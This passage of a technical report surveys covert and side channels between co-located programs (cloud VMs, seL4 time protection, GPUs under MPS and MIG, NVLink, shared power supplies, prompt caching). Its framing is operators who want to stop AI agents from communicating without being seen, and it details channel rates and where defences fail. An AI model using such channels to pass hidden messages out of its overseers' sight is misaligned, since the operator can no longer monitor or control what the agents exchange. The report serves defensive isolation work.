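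Ristenpart and colleagues did not regard covert channels as a major threat to cloud customers, because two cooperating virtual machines could usually communicate over the network. They expected the channels to matter where communication is forbidden, as in a sandbox. That case was of little concern to most customers in 2009, but it applies to agents whose operator wants to see every message.

They worried more about side channels. On Amazon's cloud, they found that the load on the cache rose with the number of visits to a neighbour's web server. On a similar computer in their own laboratory, they detected when a user of a neighbouring virtual machine pressed a key, missing only 5% of keystrokes.

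### A reliable channel in 2017

For some years, people could reasonably hope that noise would keep such channels slow. Xu and others measured a cache channel between two virtual machines at 215 bits per second, with 5% of the bits wrong. When they added a third virtual machine, the rate fell to 81 bits per second and the errors rose to 28%. By the capacity formula, the reliable rate fell from about 152 bits per second to 12.

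Even 12 may be optimistic, because the formula accounts only for flipped bits. Virtual machines also stop and start as the hypervisor shares out processor time. If the sender pauses, the receiver records bits that nobody sent, and if the receiver pauses, it misses some. A single missing bit shifts every bit after it, so ordinary error correction fails.

In *Hello from the Other Side* (2017), Maurice, Weber and colleagues solved this problem with methods adapted from wireless networks. They sent data between two virtual machines on EC2 at 45.25 kilobytes per second, and nine megabytes of test images arrived without error. Other programs on the machines slowed the channel to between 34.27 and 45.09 kilobytes per second but caused no errors. The sending and receiving programs needed no special privileges. They ran on different cores of one processor and shared its last-level cache, the largest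 one, which serves all the cores.

The team also ran a remote login session through the cache, sending commands one way and results back. They used SSH, which disconnects when data arrives corrupted. The session stayed connected with busy web servers on all three virtual machines, but became unstable under an artificial load on the machine receiving the commands, so the channel is error-free only within limits. An extreme load on the third machine could also prevent the two sides from making contact, though it only slowed a channel that was already running.

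The team rented a whole computer and put both virtual machines on the same processor, so the experiment did not test how easily two virtual machines end up sharing one. The processor was also from an older generation. But *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (2024) reports that attacks on the last-level cache are still practical.

### Why the cache is faster than air or heat

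The table compares these results with three of the air-gap channels and a memory-bus channel on EC2 that Maurice and colleagues cite from earlier work by Wu and others. The last column does not account for errors.

| Channel | What the two sides share | Bits per second | Time for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache, 2017 | Last-level cache | 362,000 | Under 1 millisecond |
| Radio from memory | Air, less than 3 m | Up to 300,000 | Under 1 millisecond |
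| Memory bus, Wu and others | Path to main memory | 100 | 2.6 seconds |
| Sound between laptops | Air, 8.2 m | 20 | 13 seconds |
| Cache, 2009 | Cache | 0.2 | 21 minutes |
| Memory bus, 2009 | Path to main memory | 0.006 | 12 hours |
| Heat between desktops | Air, up to 0.4 m | Up to 0.002 | 32 hours or more |
| Hard disk, 2009 | Disk | 0.0005 | 6 days |

The 2017 channel would move a 100-gigabyte file in about 26 days. Only radio from a computer's memory comes close.

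Much of the difference comes from the medium the two sides share. A read that misses the cache takes a few hundred processor cycles longer than one that hits, or roughly a ten-millionth of a second. A desktop computer, by comparison, takes minutes to warm its neighbour by one degree. The signal in a cache doesn't weaken with distance, and the only interference comes from other programs on the same machine.

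Sharing a chip does not guarantee a fast channel, however. The 2009 cache channel was 1.8 million times slower than the 2017 one, and slower than sending data through a pair of laptop speakers. This is partly because the receiver in 2009 had to wait for the hypervisor to switch between virtual machines, while in 2017 both sides ran at once. The rest of the difference is probably due to better engineering. A low measured rate therefore reflects the team's effort as much as the hardware. Gray made the same complaint about the tests on the VAX kernel.

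### Defences that remove sharing

Ristenpart and colleagues thought the only foolproof defence was to let customers pay for computers that nobody else uses. They calculated that if virtual machines were placed well, a customer would waste at most one computer's worth of capacity for each type of virtual machine, which is a small share of a large customer's bill. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which runs EC2, now sells this option as Dedicated Instances and Dedicated Hosts.

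A dedicated host protects customers from one another. But an AI developer's agents usually belong to a single customer, and a dedicated host can increase the risk of communication between them by putting their virtual machines on the same computer. In 2009, the researchers never saw Amazon put two virtual machines from one account on the same computer. In 2017, Maurice and colleagues used a dedicated host to get theirs onto the same one. A developer would need a separate host for each group of agents that must not communicate with the others. If a computer holds eight virtual machines and each group has nine, every group takes two computers and leaves seven of the 16 places empty.

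A provider that doesn't give each virtual machine a separate computer can still stop them from sharing a core. In 2009, Amazon's virtual machines moved among four cores and sometimes took turns on the same one. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, each standard virtual machine now keeps its own cores for as long as it runs. It therefore never shares the two smaller levels of cache, except on an older type called A1. The drawback is that nobody else can use those cores when they are idle.

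Some processors can also run two programs on one core at once, a feature called simultaneous multithreading. AWS never splits such a core between customers. The developers of Firecracker, the AWS program for running very small virtual machines, recommend that anyone who hosts it turn the feature off. Flatcar, a version of Linux for servers, leaves it on by default because turning it off can slow a machine substantially.

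Many hypervisors save memory by keeping one copy of any page that is identical in several virtual machines. Writing to a shared page takes longer than writing to an ordinary one, and *RogueRFM* (2025) cites a covert channel between two virtual machines based on that delay. AWS doesn't share pages between virtual machines, and the Firecracker developers also advise against it. Without sharing, if 1,000 agents each had a virtual machine with the same 500 megabytes of system software in memory, the copies would take up 500 gigabytes instead of half a gigabyte.

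Banning shared pages slows the cache channels but doesn't close them. Maurice and colleagues, whose own channel needed no shared pages, cite a quiet laboratory test in which the fastest channel with shared memory carried 496 kilobytes per second and the one without it carried 67.

Files need a similar separation. Abudraham and colleagues found that the timing signal weakened greatly or disappeared when each virtual machine had its own storage device, or when its reads bypassed the host's page cache. With either change, the host can no longer read a common file once for all the virtual machines, and reading from storage can take orders of magnitude longer than reading from memory.

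The last-level cache is the main gap in this scheme. AWS says its design prevents leaks through processor resources that virtual machines don't share, but acknowledges that some sizes of virtual machine share last-level cache, which is the cache Maurice and colleagues used. AWS doesn't describe any partitioning of this cache. Customers can choose a virtual machine big enough to get a whole cache to itself, which on a typical Intel server with two processors means renting half the server.

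Partitioning the cache would suit small virtual machines better, but a program whose data no longer fits in its share will slow down. Main memory stays shared either way. In a laboratory test, a channel through the memory chips carried 51 kilobytes per second between virtual machines, with an error rate of about 4%. This channel works even between two separate processors in one computer.

All these measures separate one virtual machine from another. If a developer rents one large virtual machine and runs a hundred agents in containers inside it, AWS's choice of cores does not separate those agents from each other. AWS's Nitro Enclaves can split a virtual machine into parts that each have their own cores and memory. However, each enclave takes at least one full core, which is a lot for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model to reply.

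### Defences that add noise or blur the clock

AWS also rents cheaper virtual machines that take turns on a core. At each switch, AWS clears the traces that the previous virtual machine left in the core's own caches. But how long a virtual machine waits for its turn may still depend on how much the others run, and this delay could carry a signal. AWS may also move the virtual machines between cores, which would make the signal less regular.

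Other proposals allow the sharing but try to mask the signal with noise, for instance by having the processor make extra, random use of the cache. The 2017 results are discouraging for this approach. The heaviest load on EC2 slowed the channel by only 24%. On an ordinary computer in the laboratory, a single demanding program halved the channel's speed, but that still left 36 kilobytes per second. Deliberate noise could be better targeted than an ordinary workload, but it uses up memory bandwidth that customers are paying for.

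Coarser clocks make the receiver's measurements less precise. Virtual machines in a cloud already agree on the time only to within milliseconds, but the 2017 channel worked anyway because each side needed an accurate clock only for its own measurements. A provider would have to make those local clocks coarser too, as Hu did on the VAX, where fuzzy time cut the channel's rate about a hundredfold. The same reduction would cut 362,000 bits per second to about 3,600, still 36 times the rate considered high in the Orange Book.

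| Defence | Effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate computers | Removes all sharing inside the computer | Partly empty computers for each group |
| Separate cores | Removes sharing of cores and their private caches | Idle cores |
| No merged memory pages | Removes shared pages | Duplicate copies in memory |
| Separate storage devices | Removes or greatly weakens the page-cache signal | Slower reads of common files |
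| Partitioned last-level cache | Removes sharing of that cache | Less cache for each virtual machine |
| Clearing a core between turns | Removes traces, but not differences in waiting time | Time spent at each switch |
| Random cache activity | Adds noise | Extra memory traffic |
| Coarser clocks | Makes measurements less precise | Inaccurate time for every program |

### A proof of isolation that leaves out time

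In 2026, AWS introduced a hypervisor component whose isolation it has proved mathematically. According to Saidi in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the component controls all access to the memory, processor state and devices of virtual machines on the company's Graviton5 processors. The proof establishes that no unauthorized party can read or change a virtual machine's private data, and that the code meets its specification. Becker, Chong and colleagues report that the proof has about 330,000 lines, which a computer has checked. It covers the core operations for managing virtual machines, but does not yet cover some handling of devices and interrupts.

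This proof is much stronger evidence than testing could provide, and it should rule out many storage channels through the code it covers. But none of the properties that AWS lists concerns how long an operation takes, and the proof assumes that the hardware works correctly. A cache is working correctly even when it slows one program because another is busy, so two virtual machines could exchange messages through it without contradicting the proof. To extend the guarantee to timing, the system would have to divide up the caches and the processor's time, and someone would have to prove that the division holds.

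## An operating system built to close timing channels

Researchers at UNSW Sydney and partner institutions have been trying since 2018 to divide up caches and processor time in this way, and to prove that the division holds. They work with a microkernel called seL4. The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, and a microkernel keeps this part small by leaving most services to ordinary programs. seL4's developers have proved, with a computer checking each step, that its code matches its specification and that programs can't use any state the kernel handles as a storage channel. But Heiser and Klein (2019) pointed out in *Can We Prove Time Protection?* that these proofs don't model time, so they can't rule out any timing channels.

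### Divide, reset and wait

*Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2019) describes a set of kernel mechanisms that together stop one domain's activity from affecting how fast another runs. A domain is a group of programs that the security policy treats as a unit, such as one AI agent with its tools, or a team of agents that are allowed to communicate freely. Time protection leaves the clocks unchanged and tries to remove the timing differences they could measure, whereas fuzzy time on the VAX made the clocks inaccurate.

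The kernel divides the large caches between domains. Memory consists of pages, usually of 4 kilobytes, and the address of a page determines which section of a large cache its data can occupy. This section is the page's "colour". If two domains have pages of different colours, neither can push the other's data out of the cache. A cache of size S, with w possible places for each piece of data and pages of size P, has

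S / (wP)

colours. For a 256-kilobyte cache with eight places, this gives 256 / (8 × 4) = 8 colours, so at most eight domains can have a section of their own.

Each core also has smaller caches, a table of recent address translations and predictors of which instructions come next. The kernel can't colour this hardware, so the domains take turns on the core and the kernel resets the hardware at every switch. The reset itself creates a timing channel, because a cache must first save any changed data to memory, and this takes longer if the last domain changed a lot. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed time has passed before it starts the next domain.

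The kernel is also a shared resource. Ge and colleagues gave two programs separate sections of the cache but let them share one kernel, and one program could still send the other 395 bits per second through the traces that the kernel's code left in the cache. To prevent this, they gave each domain a private copy of the kernel. On the Intel machine they used, all domains still share only about 9.5 kilobytes of kernel data per core.

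At the end of a domain's turn, the kernel does the following:

1. It blocks interrupts (signals from devices) that belong to the old domain. Otherwise the old domain could arrange for one to arrive during the next domain's turn.
2. It changes to the new domain's copy of the kernel and enables that domain's interrupts.
3. It resets the caches, tables and predictors inside the core.
4. It loads the remaining shared kernel data in a fixed order.
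5. It waits until a set time after the turn ended, about 60 microseconds in the tests.
6. It starts the new domain.

### Tests on Intel and Arm processors

Ge and colleagues tested the design on an Intel Core i7-4770 and an older Arm Cortex-A9. For each channel, one program tried to send random symbols and another measured how long its own work took. The team then estimated the mutual information,

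M = H(S) − H(S | T),

which is the receiver's uncertainty about the symbol S before it sees the time T, minus its uncertainty afterwards. Random noise makes M slightly positive even if nothing leaks. To find out how much, the team shuffled the measured times among the symbols, which destroys any real connection, and recalculated M a hundred times. A result above the 95% limit of these shuffled values counts as a leak, unless it is under one millibit (a thousandth of a bit), which is too small for the method to resolve.

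| Shared part of the processor | Intel, before | Intel, after (noise limit) | Arm, before | Arm, after (noise limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| First-level instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| Address translation table | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Branch target predictor | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
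| Branch history predictor | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | – | – |

All figures are in millibits per symbol. The noise limit varies a great deal between tests, so an "after" figure means little without it.

By this measure, time protection closed every channel on the Arm processor and all but one on the Intel processor, where the second-level cache still leaked 50.5 millibits. If the two programs alternate in turns of one millisecond, as in the kernel test, that is about 25 bits per second, enough to pass a 256-bit key in about ten seconds. Ge and colleagues traced most of the leak to the data prefetcher, a circuit that predicts which data a program will need next and fetches it. Turning it off cut the leak to 6.4 millibits. They suspected that the rest came from the instruction prefetcher, which can't be turned off.

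Clearing every cache in the Intel processor did close this channel, but made each switch take 271 microseconds instead of 30. With turns of 10 milliseconds, switching takes about 3% of the processor's time instead of 0.3%.

The team also ran standard calculations that had half of the cache and alternated turns with an idle domain. Time protection slowed them by an average of 3.4% on Intel and 1.1% on Arm, with worst cases of 11% and 7%. These figures include the slowdown from switching domains and from the smaller cache, but not the time given to the idle domain.

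The Arm result doesn't carry over to newer Arm processors. The group had earlier found that these contain state that no instruction can clear, which creates fast channels that no operating system can close. Even on the Intel chip, the kernel had no instruction for clearing just the first-level caches, so it had to fill them with its own data, relying on guesses about undocumented hardware. Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection*, the UNSW group's project page, still describes complete time protection as impossible on present hardware.

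### A reset instruction for open processors

seL4 lacked an instruction that resets everything inside a core. Researchers can't add one to an Intel chip, but they can to an open design based on RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may use and extend. Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, added an instruction called fence.t to CVA6, a fairly simple open processor core. They ran the modified core on a reprogrammable chip with an experimental version of seL4, and compared several ways of resetting the core. The table gives the results for one version of the first-level data cache.

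| Method | Leak per symbol (millibits) | Noise limit | Clock cycles per switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1,629 | 0.5 | 1,243 |
| Existing instructions only | 1,165 | 0.5 | 40,650 |
| Clear the well-known components | 10.7 | 1.6 | 4,073 |
| Clear a longer list of components | 248.4 | 10.0 | 4,067 |
| Reset everything except listed state | 21.9 | 27.8 | 4,125 |

Clearing more components made the measured leak larger. The reset signal reached different parts of the core at slightly different times, so information could move from a part that had not yet been reset into one that had. This leak was small, and it became easier to see once other sources of noise were gone.

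The last method worked because Wistoff and colleagues reset every storage element in the core except the few whose contents a program needs in order to continue. They had to list only those exceptions, rather than every dangerous part. Lampson had doubted that anyone could identify every channel in a complex system. This method makes that unnecessary, at least inside the core, because any part the designers overlook is reset anyway.

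The fixed waiting time was also essential. With a cache that saves changed data only when it has to, a reset without the wait leaked nearly 8 bits per turn, compared with 1.6 bits with no defence. The full reset with the wait takes about 22,000 cycles for this kind of cache, or 2.1% of the processor's time at a billion cycles and a thousand switches per second. The extra circuits take up less than half a percent of the core's area.

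CVA6 executes instructions in order, whereas fast processors rearrange them. *fence.t.s* (Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, 2024) therefore studies OpenC910, a commercial core that does rearrange them. Such a core keeps a table of where each of a program's values is stored. The table affects timing, so it has to be reset, but resetting it would lose the program's data. To prevent this, the kernel copies the values to memory before the reset and restores them afterwards. The measured channels closed, and programs slowed by 1.0% on average when they ran in turns of 10 milliseconds.

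In *Minimal Partitioning Kernel with Time Protection and Predictability*, Karlsson independently tested the instruction with a much smaller kernel than seL4 and found that it improved security there too, in combination with a private block of fast memory.

These results are still measurements, and Ge and colleagues noted that sampled data can never prove that a leak does not exist. In one CVA6 test the noise limit was 162 millibits, so a leak of ten millibits could easily have gone unnoticed. With one-millisecond turns, ten millibits per symbol is five bits per second, too high a rate to be accepted without scrutiny under the Orange Book. Better tools do find more leaks, and Wistoff (2024) reported in a talk that AutoCC, a program that searches a chip design for timing channels, had found three in CVA6, which the researchers then fixed.

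### What is proved, and under which assumptions

Nobody can predict exactly how a processor will access memory, because the chip may reorder instructions and manufacturers leave such details unspecified so that they can change them. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by recording only the set of addresses the kernel might touch, not when it touches them. If the set contains addresses 1 and 2, the proof covers every sequence of reads and writes to those two addresses, however long.

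Their main theorem, which a computer has checked, is conditional. It applies to any kernel that meets three conditions:

- The kernel already keeps domains' data confidential in the ordinary sense, and the set of touched addresses doesn't depend on another domain's secrets.
- During a domain's turn, the kernel touches only addresses in that domain's own partition, apart from a small amount of shared kernel data that gets separate treatment.
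- Every switch between domains carries out the reset and the wait correctly.

If all three hold, no secret of one domain can reach another through the caches, the rest of the modelled processor state or the clock. The theorem also depends on assumptions about the hardware:

- There is one core, and it runs one program at a time.
- The reset returns all timing-related state inside the core to a fixed value.
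- Colouring really does keep the domains' data apart in the larger caches.
- How the hardware behaves during a turn depends only on state that the running domain is allowed to observe.
- The longest possible duration of a switch is known.

The theorem covers domains that are not allowed to communicate at all. Nobody has yet proved that seL4 meets the three conditions. In 2023 Buckley and colleagues were still repairing seL4's older proofs, which their changes had broken. They had made no significant progress on the part that connects the kernel's abstract description to its code. Each chip needs its own proof of the hardware assumptions.

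The attempt still exposed a mistake in the 2019 design. Loading the shared kernel data in a fixed order (step 4 above) was supposed to leave the cache in a known state. Buckley and colleagues found that it doesn't, because the result depends on the cache's unpublished rules for discarding data. They now think seL4 can shrink this shared data to a few public items that the kernel always reads in the same order, which would make the step unnecessary.

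### Progress in 2025 and 2026

The project stopped when its Australian funding ran out and restarted in January 2025 with money from the Cyberagentur, a German government agency for cybersecurity research. According to Cyberagentur's *Vertrauenswürdige Technische Wertschöpfungsketten*, the new, more ambitious programme aims to verify the fence.t instruction in CVA6 and to prove that untrusted components of a complete system cannot leak information through timing channels.

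The proof for seL4 is unfinished. In a September talk, *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) explained that the original approach ran into trouble because many older proofs assume that reading memory changes nothing, but recording each touched address is a change. After the team made some repairs, more than 685 places in the proofs were still broken. The team now fixes the set of permitted addresses in advance and proves that the kernel's references never point outside it. The proof for seL4's abstract model is in progress, and the proof for the actual code comes after that.

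seL4 also still needs a safe waiting time for switches between domains. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) describes work to revive an older method for calculating the longest time seL4's operations can take. Without a reliable figure, a switch could occasionally overrun its fixed time and reveal something about the previous domain.

Sison's talk also covered one-way communication, which is closer to what an operator of AI agents might want. Suppose agent A may send data to agent B, but B may not reply. If they share a block of memory, B's reading changes what is in the cache, and A can detect the change, which creates a forbidden channel from B to A. Varun Sethu, a student in the group, tested several remedies. Having the kernel copy the data between separate blocks closed the backward channel but added 19 to 34% overhead per page. Reserving colours for the shared memory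 used up too many of them, as colours are scarce, and the loading trick from 2019 still leaked. The group has since moved to an experimental RISC-V system whose largest cache can be cleared one partition at a time, and is adding the necessary waiting time.

A RISC-V task group is considering whether to add the reset instruction to the standard, according to Trustworthy Systems. Until processor makers adopt something like it, an operator can't buy a mainstream server that meets the proof's assumptions.

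### Programs that run at the same moment

Taking turns works only if the domains never run at the same time. Two programs running on different cores still compete for the path to memory, as they did on the VAX. Ge and colleagues found no mainstream hardware that could divide this path strictly. They judged Intel's feature for limiting each core's share of memory bandwidth insufficient against covert channels because its limits were only approximate. In an earlier version of the paper, Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) called closing this channel "likely impossible with current hardware". Six years later, Wistoff still listed memory and the connections between cores as under investigation.

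To stop covert channels, Ge and colleagues therefore required that only one domain run at a time across all the machine's cores. The National Computer Security Center's manual had described much the same remedy in 1993. Ge and colleagues dropped this requirement for public clouds and dealt only with side channels there, for a reason similar to that of Ristenpart and colleagues.

An operator of agents would lose much more to this rule than the few percent in the benchmarks. With eight colours, one machine could host eight agents that must not communicate, each with an eighth of the machine's time and memory. The 1,000 agents in the Fermat run would need 125 such machines. An agent's turns would also go unused while it waited for the model, because the kernel couldn't give the spare time to another agent without revealing that the first one was idle. As with separate rooms or computers, it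 would be cheaper to group agents that may communicate.

Agents also mostly rely on tools written for Linux. Ge and colleagues saw no fundamental reason why Linux couldn't have time protection, but Linux has far more shared data to divide than seL4. They thought time protection would be easier to add to a small hypervisor such as Xen.

Memory chips also have internal state, and Buckley and colleagues left such components out of their model. New memory features can create further timing channels. *When Mitigations Backfire* (2025) examines a defence against RowHammer, a fault in which heavy use of one row of memory corrupts the rows next to it. The defence sometimes blocks a whole memory channel for 350 nanoseconds, so a program can detect its neighbour's activity even when each has its own bank of memory. The paper proposes a modified defence that removes this signal, but the example shows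 that a hardware change made for an unrelated reason can invalidate an assumption about timing.

### Heat, power and radio

Buckley and colleagues excluded temperature, power consumption, radio emissions and sound because exploiting them generally requires physical access or at least proximity, but co-located agents are by definition close to each other. Resetting the caches doesn't cool the chip, and 60 microseconds is far too short for the heat to dissipate, so the thermal channel within a server would remain open unless the operator also withheld the temperature readings.

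Even that may not be enough on some processors. Many chips lower their clock speed when they get hot, so heat from one agent's turn could slow down the next agent's work, and the second agent could detect this with only a clock. Such a chip wouldn't satisfy the proof's assumptions, because a program's speed would depend on something the reset doesn't clear. Running the processor at a fixed speed, low enough that it never overheats, should remove this effect but would slow down every agent's work.

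## Servers that run AI models

Time protection applies to a computer's main processor, but servers for AI models do most of their calculations on graphics processors (GPUs). A GPU has its own memory and caches, and a large one has about a hundred processing units that each run many small tasks at once. The main public experiments all used GPUs from NVIDIA, which publishes little about their inner workings, so researchers had to run tests to find out what two programs on a GPU share.

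AI servers also connect their GPUs to one another. NVIDIA's DGX-1 server, for example, has eight GPUs joined by a fast connection called NVLink, which lets a GPU read the memory of another GPU it is directly connected to. Several boards may share one power supply. The service that runs a model answers many users at once, and may reuse work it did for one user to answer another faster.

### Two programs on one GPU

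Programs normally take turns on an NVIDIA GPU. This can leave much of the chip idle, so NVIDIA offers software called Multi-Process Service (MPS) that lets several programs run at once. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) describes MPS as NVIDIA's default way of doing this.

In 2017, Naghibijouybari and colleagues showed that two programs running at the same time on one GPU could pass more than 4 million bits per second without errors. The programs competed for caches, arithmetic units and memory, according to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024). To interfere fully, they had to run on the same processing units. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018) explains that the team first worked out how the GPU assigns work to these units. The programs could then share units by choosing the size of their jobs,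 as long as neither used up a unit's resources.

Covert channels are also faster on newer GPUs. In *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, Han and Talbot (2026) tested three generations of data-centre GPU under MPS. The sender signalled by keeping the circuits that fetch data busy, and the receiver detected the signal by timing its own reads. With fewer than 1% of the bits wrong, the channel carried 20 million bits per second on the V100, 27 million on the A100 and 44 million on the H100. At the highest rate, a 100-gigabyte file takes about five hours to send, compared with 26 days over the 2017 processor-cache channel on Amazon's cloud.

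Most of that difference comes from parallel transmission. Han and Talbot placed a sender and a receiver on each of the H100's 132 processing units and added up the rates. One pair carried about 330,000 bits per second, roughly the same rate as the channel on Amazon's cloud. Two agents would have to spread their programs over the whole GPU to reach the full rate.

Neither program needed special privileges, but both had to run their own code on the GPU. Running only one program at a time would stop this channel, but it would leave idle the capacity that MPS is meant to use. MPS also gives little protection against interference in general. On an A100, one very small program slowed another program's matrix multiplication by a factor of 750.

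### Neighbouring GPUs in one server

Programs on separate GPUs can still communicate covertly if NVLink connects the GPUs. *Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with two GPUs in a DGX-1. When a program on one GPU uses memory that belongs to another, the second GPU caches the data. Programs on the two GPUs can then signal through that cache, much as two virtual machines can through a shared processor cache.

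The channel carried 3.95 megabytes (31.6 million bits) per second, and an average of 1.3% of the bits were wrong over 1,000 runs. By the capacity formula, that leaves about 28 million reliable bits per second. An ordinary user account was enough if it could run programs on two directly linked GPUs.

Dutta and colleagues tested the channel on an otherwise idle machine and did not report a test with other programs running. They suggested that the sender and receiver could keep other programs away by claiming the GPUs' spare resources. Their DGX-1 used the P100, a GPU older than the V100, but they expected the method to work on other servers after some adjustment.

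Their channel bypasses any defence that only divides up a single GPU. To counter it, they proposed monitoring traffic on the links and keeping each program's data on the GPU that uses it. If normal programs exchanged data only in large, infrequent transfers, the many small transfers a covert channel needs would be easier to notice.

The links can carry a signal even without the neighbour's cache. In *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025), one program put traffic on an NVLink connection while another measured how long its own transfers took. This channel carried about 70,600 bits per second with 4.78% errors, equivalent to about 51,000 reliable bits per second. The researchers tested their methods on a DGX-1 and on a Google cloud server with V100s. The sender and receiver ran on different GPUs in the same machine or virtual machine, and neither needed administrator rights.

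NVIDIA's performance counters made reception even simpler, because ordinary programs could read them and some report the total traffic on a link, including other users' traffic. NVIDIA has since released a driver update that lets an administrator restrict access to the counters, but Zhang and colleagues pointed out that cloud customers can usually install an older driver. An operator can prevent agents from doing this by not giving them administrator rights in their virtual machines.

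The counters also leaked information between virtual machines that had separate GPUs. A program in one virtual machine could identify which of 50 cartoon characters another was drawing about 88% of the time. This was a side channel, so the leak was unintentional, but a cooperating sender could presumably vary its traffic on purpose to send messages. The team had created both virtual machines inside one rented server, so the result doesn't establish that Google puts different customers on linked GPUs. However, an operator who divides a rented server among several agents would create much the same arrangement.

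Restricting the counters should close this leak, because the program could not slow the other virtual machine's transfers and so had no delay to measure. The restriction is less effective inside one virtual machine, where timing alone identified the characters with a score of over 83%. Limiting the counters to one reading per second left a score above 40%, compared with 2% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues did not test newer generations of NVLink or the switches that connect GPUs in many later servers.

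### What dividing a GPU separates

NVIDIA's most strongly isolated form of GPU sharing, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), divides a GPU into as many as seven instances, each with its own processing units, section of the large cache, memory controllers and memory. NVIDIA's *MIG-Backed vGPU* says that programs on different instances can run simultaneously "without competing for shared resources". Han and Talbot reported that MIG stops their slowdown attack because the programs no longer share processing units, and it should stop their covert channels for the same reason.

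But the division is incomplete. Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, found that all instances still shared the GPU's last-level table of recent address translations. Two programs in different instances on a commercial cloud exchanged up to 31,000 bits per second, with about 99.8% accuracy, by competing for space in that table. They still exchanged more than 25,000 bits per second while customers' programs were training neural networks. The team reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022, and NVIDIA later said it had mitigated the leak in its next generation, Hopper, which includes the H100.

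In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues then tested the H100. They confirmed that a program in one instance can't push another instance's data out of the cache. However, GPUs have memory barriers, instructions that make earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin. A barrier in one instance delayed certain reads in the others by under 1%, but the delay was steady enough to carry up to 1,570 reliable bits per second. With two other programs running, the rate fell to between 770 and 930 bits per second, depending on how busy they were.

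The Grace Hopper GH200, a module that combines a main processor with a GPU, has hardware counters that track how often the GPU uses each region of the main processor's memory. It moves busy regions into the GPU's own memory. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found in *PAGE404* that all MIG instances share one pool of these counters. Two programs in separate instances and separate containers used the pool to pass 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate. A second channel, through the driver software that both containers shared, carried 8,100 bits per second with a 4% error rate.

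*Behind Bars* also notes that instances share the connection between the GPU and the main processor. *Veiled Pathways* describes further channels between instances through parts outside the processing units, including one that depends on changes in the memory's clock speed.

| What the two programs share | Hardware | Bits per second | Errors | Main countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU, 2017 | One GPU | Over 4 million | None | One program at a time |
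| Data-fetching circuits | H100 with MPS | 44 million | Under 1% | MIG |
| A neighbouring GPU's cache | DGX-1 with P100s | 31.6 million | 1.3% | GPUs without a link |
| NVLink | Servers with P100s or V100s | 70,600 | 4.78% | GPUs without a link |
| Table of address translations | Ampere generation with MIG | 31,000 | About 0.2% | Newer GPU |
| Counters of memory use | GH200 with MIG | 8,500 | 1.5% | Whole module for one group |
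| Effects of memory barriers | H100 with MIG | 1,570 | Already deducted | Whole GPU for one group |

On the H100, the fastest of these channels with MIG is about 28,000 times slower than the fastest with MPS. Sending a 100-gigabyte file would take about 16 years with MIG instead of five hours with MPS, but sending a 256-bit key with MIG would still take only about a sixth of a second.

### How the makers responded

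NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not consider their finding a security issue. It described the leak as coarse-grained and said that tenants who don't trust each other do not share NVLink. The researchers replied that their attack doesn't require tenants to share NVLink.

"Coarse-grained" is a fair description of the side channel, which let the researchers identify a neighbour's workload and estimate how much text a language model was processing, but not read the text. Coarseness matters less for a covert channel, where the sender chooses what to send. A rate of 8,500 bits per second is 85 times the rate the Orange Book called high. NVIDIA's point about tenants doesn't apply to agents that belong to the same tenant.

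Nvidia took *Behind Bars* more seriously. It asked the team to delay publication by three months and said that its newer Blackwell GPUs isolate instances better, which weakens the signal. It gave no details of any plan for Hopper. AMD, whose MI300X GPU has a similar feature, investigated the attack and said it would advise customers to follow established practice against side channels. Gu and colleagues had no AMD hardware, so they could not test whether the channel exists there.

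Nazaraliyev and colleagues would prefer to give each MIG instance its own counters and isolate its use of the driver. NVIDIA's virtual GPUs provide separate drivers, but not on Arm-based machines such as the GH200. Even with separate drivers, the signal might move to the software that manages them.

### Boards that share only a power supply

Two boards can communicate without a data link if they share a power supply. In 2020, Giechaskiel and colleagues demonstrated this in an experiment called C3APSULe. A program on one board varied that board's power use, which slightly changed the voltage the shared supply delivered to the other. According to *On the Security Challenges and Risks of Multi-Tenant FPGAs in the Cloud* (2020), the sender could be an ordinary processor, a GPU or an FPGA, a type of rewirable chip. The receiver was always an FPGA on a separate board.

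This channel is more practical for an agent than a probe on a power cable, because the receiver was a circuit that a user can load as software. *Security of Cloud FPGAs* reports that the channel worked despite normal changes in power and temperature. It also describes a related channel between two FPGA chips in one package, which carried more than 4.6 million bits per second. Channels between separate boards presumably can't come close to that rate, because the power supply and the boards' regulators smooth out fast changes in voltage.

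Rules against sharing processors, memory or networks don't block a channel that runs through a shared power supply. An operator can remove the channel by using separate power supplies, or can keep agents from programming any FPGA that shares a supply with another agent's hardware. The second measure requires knowing which boards share a supply, and a cloud customer usually can't see that.

### Response times that depend on other users' prompts

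Agents can affect one another through the model service without running any code on its GPUs. A language model processes a prompt and stores intermediate results before it answers. Many services keep these results for a while and reuse them if another prompt begins with the same words. This reuse, called prompt caching, makes the first word of the answer arrive sooner.

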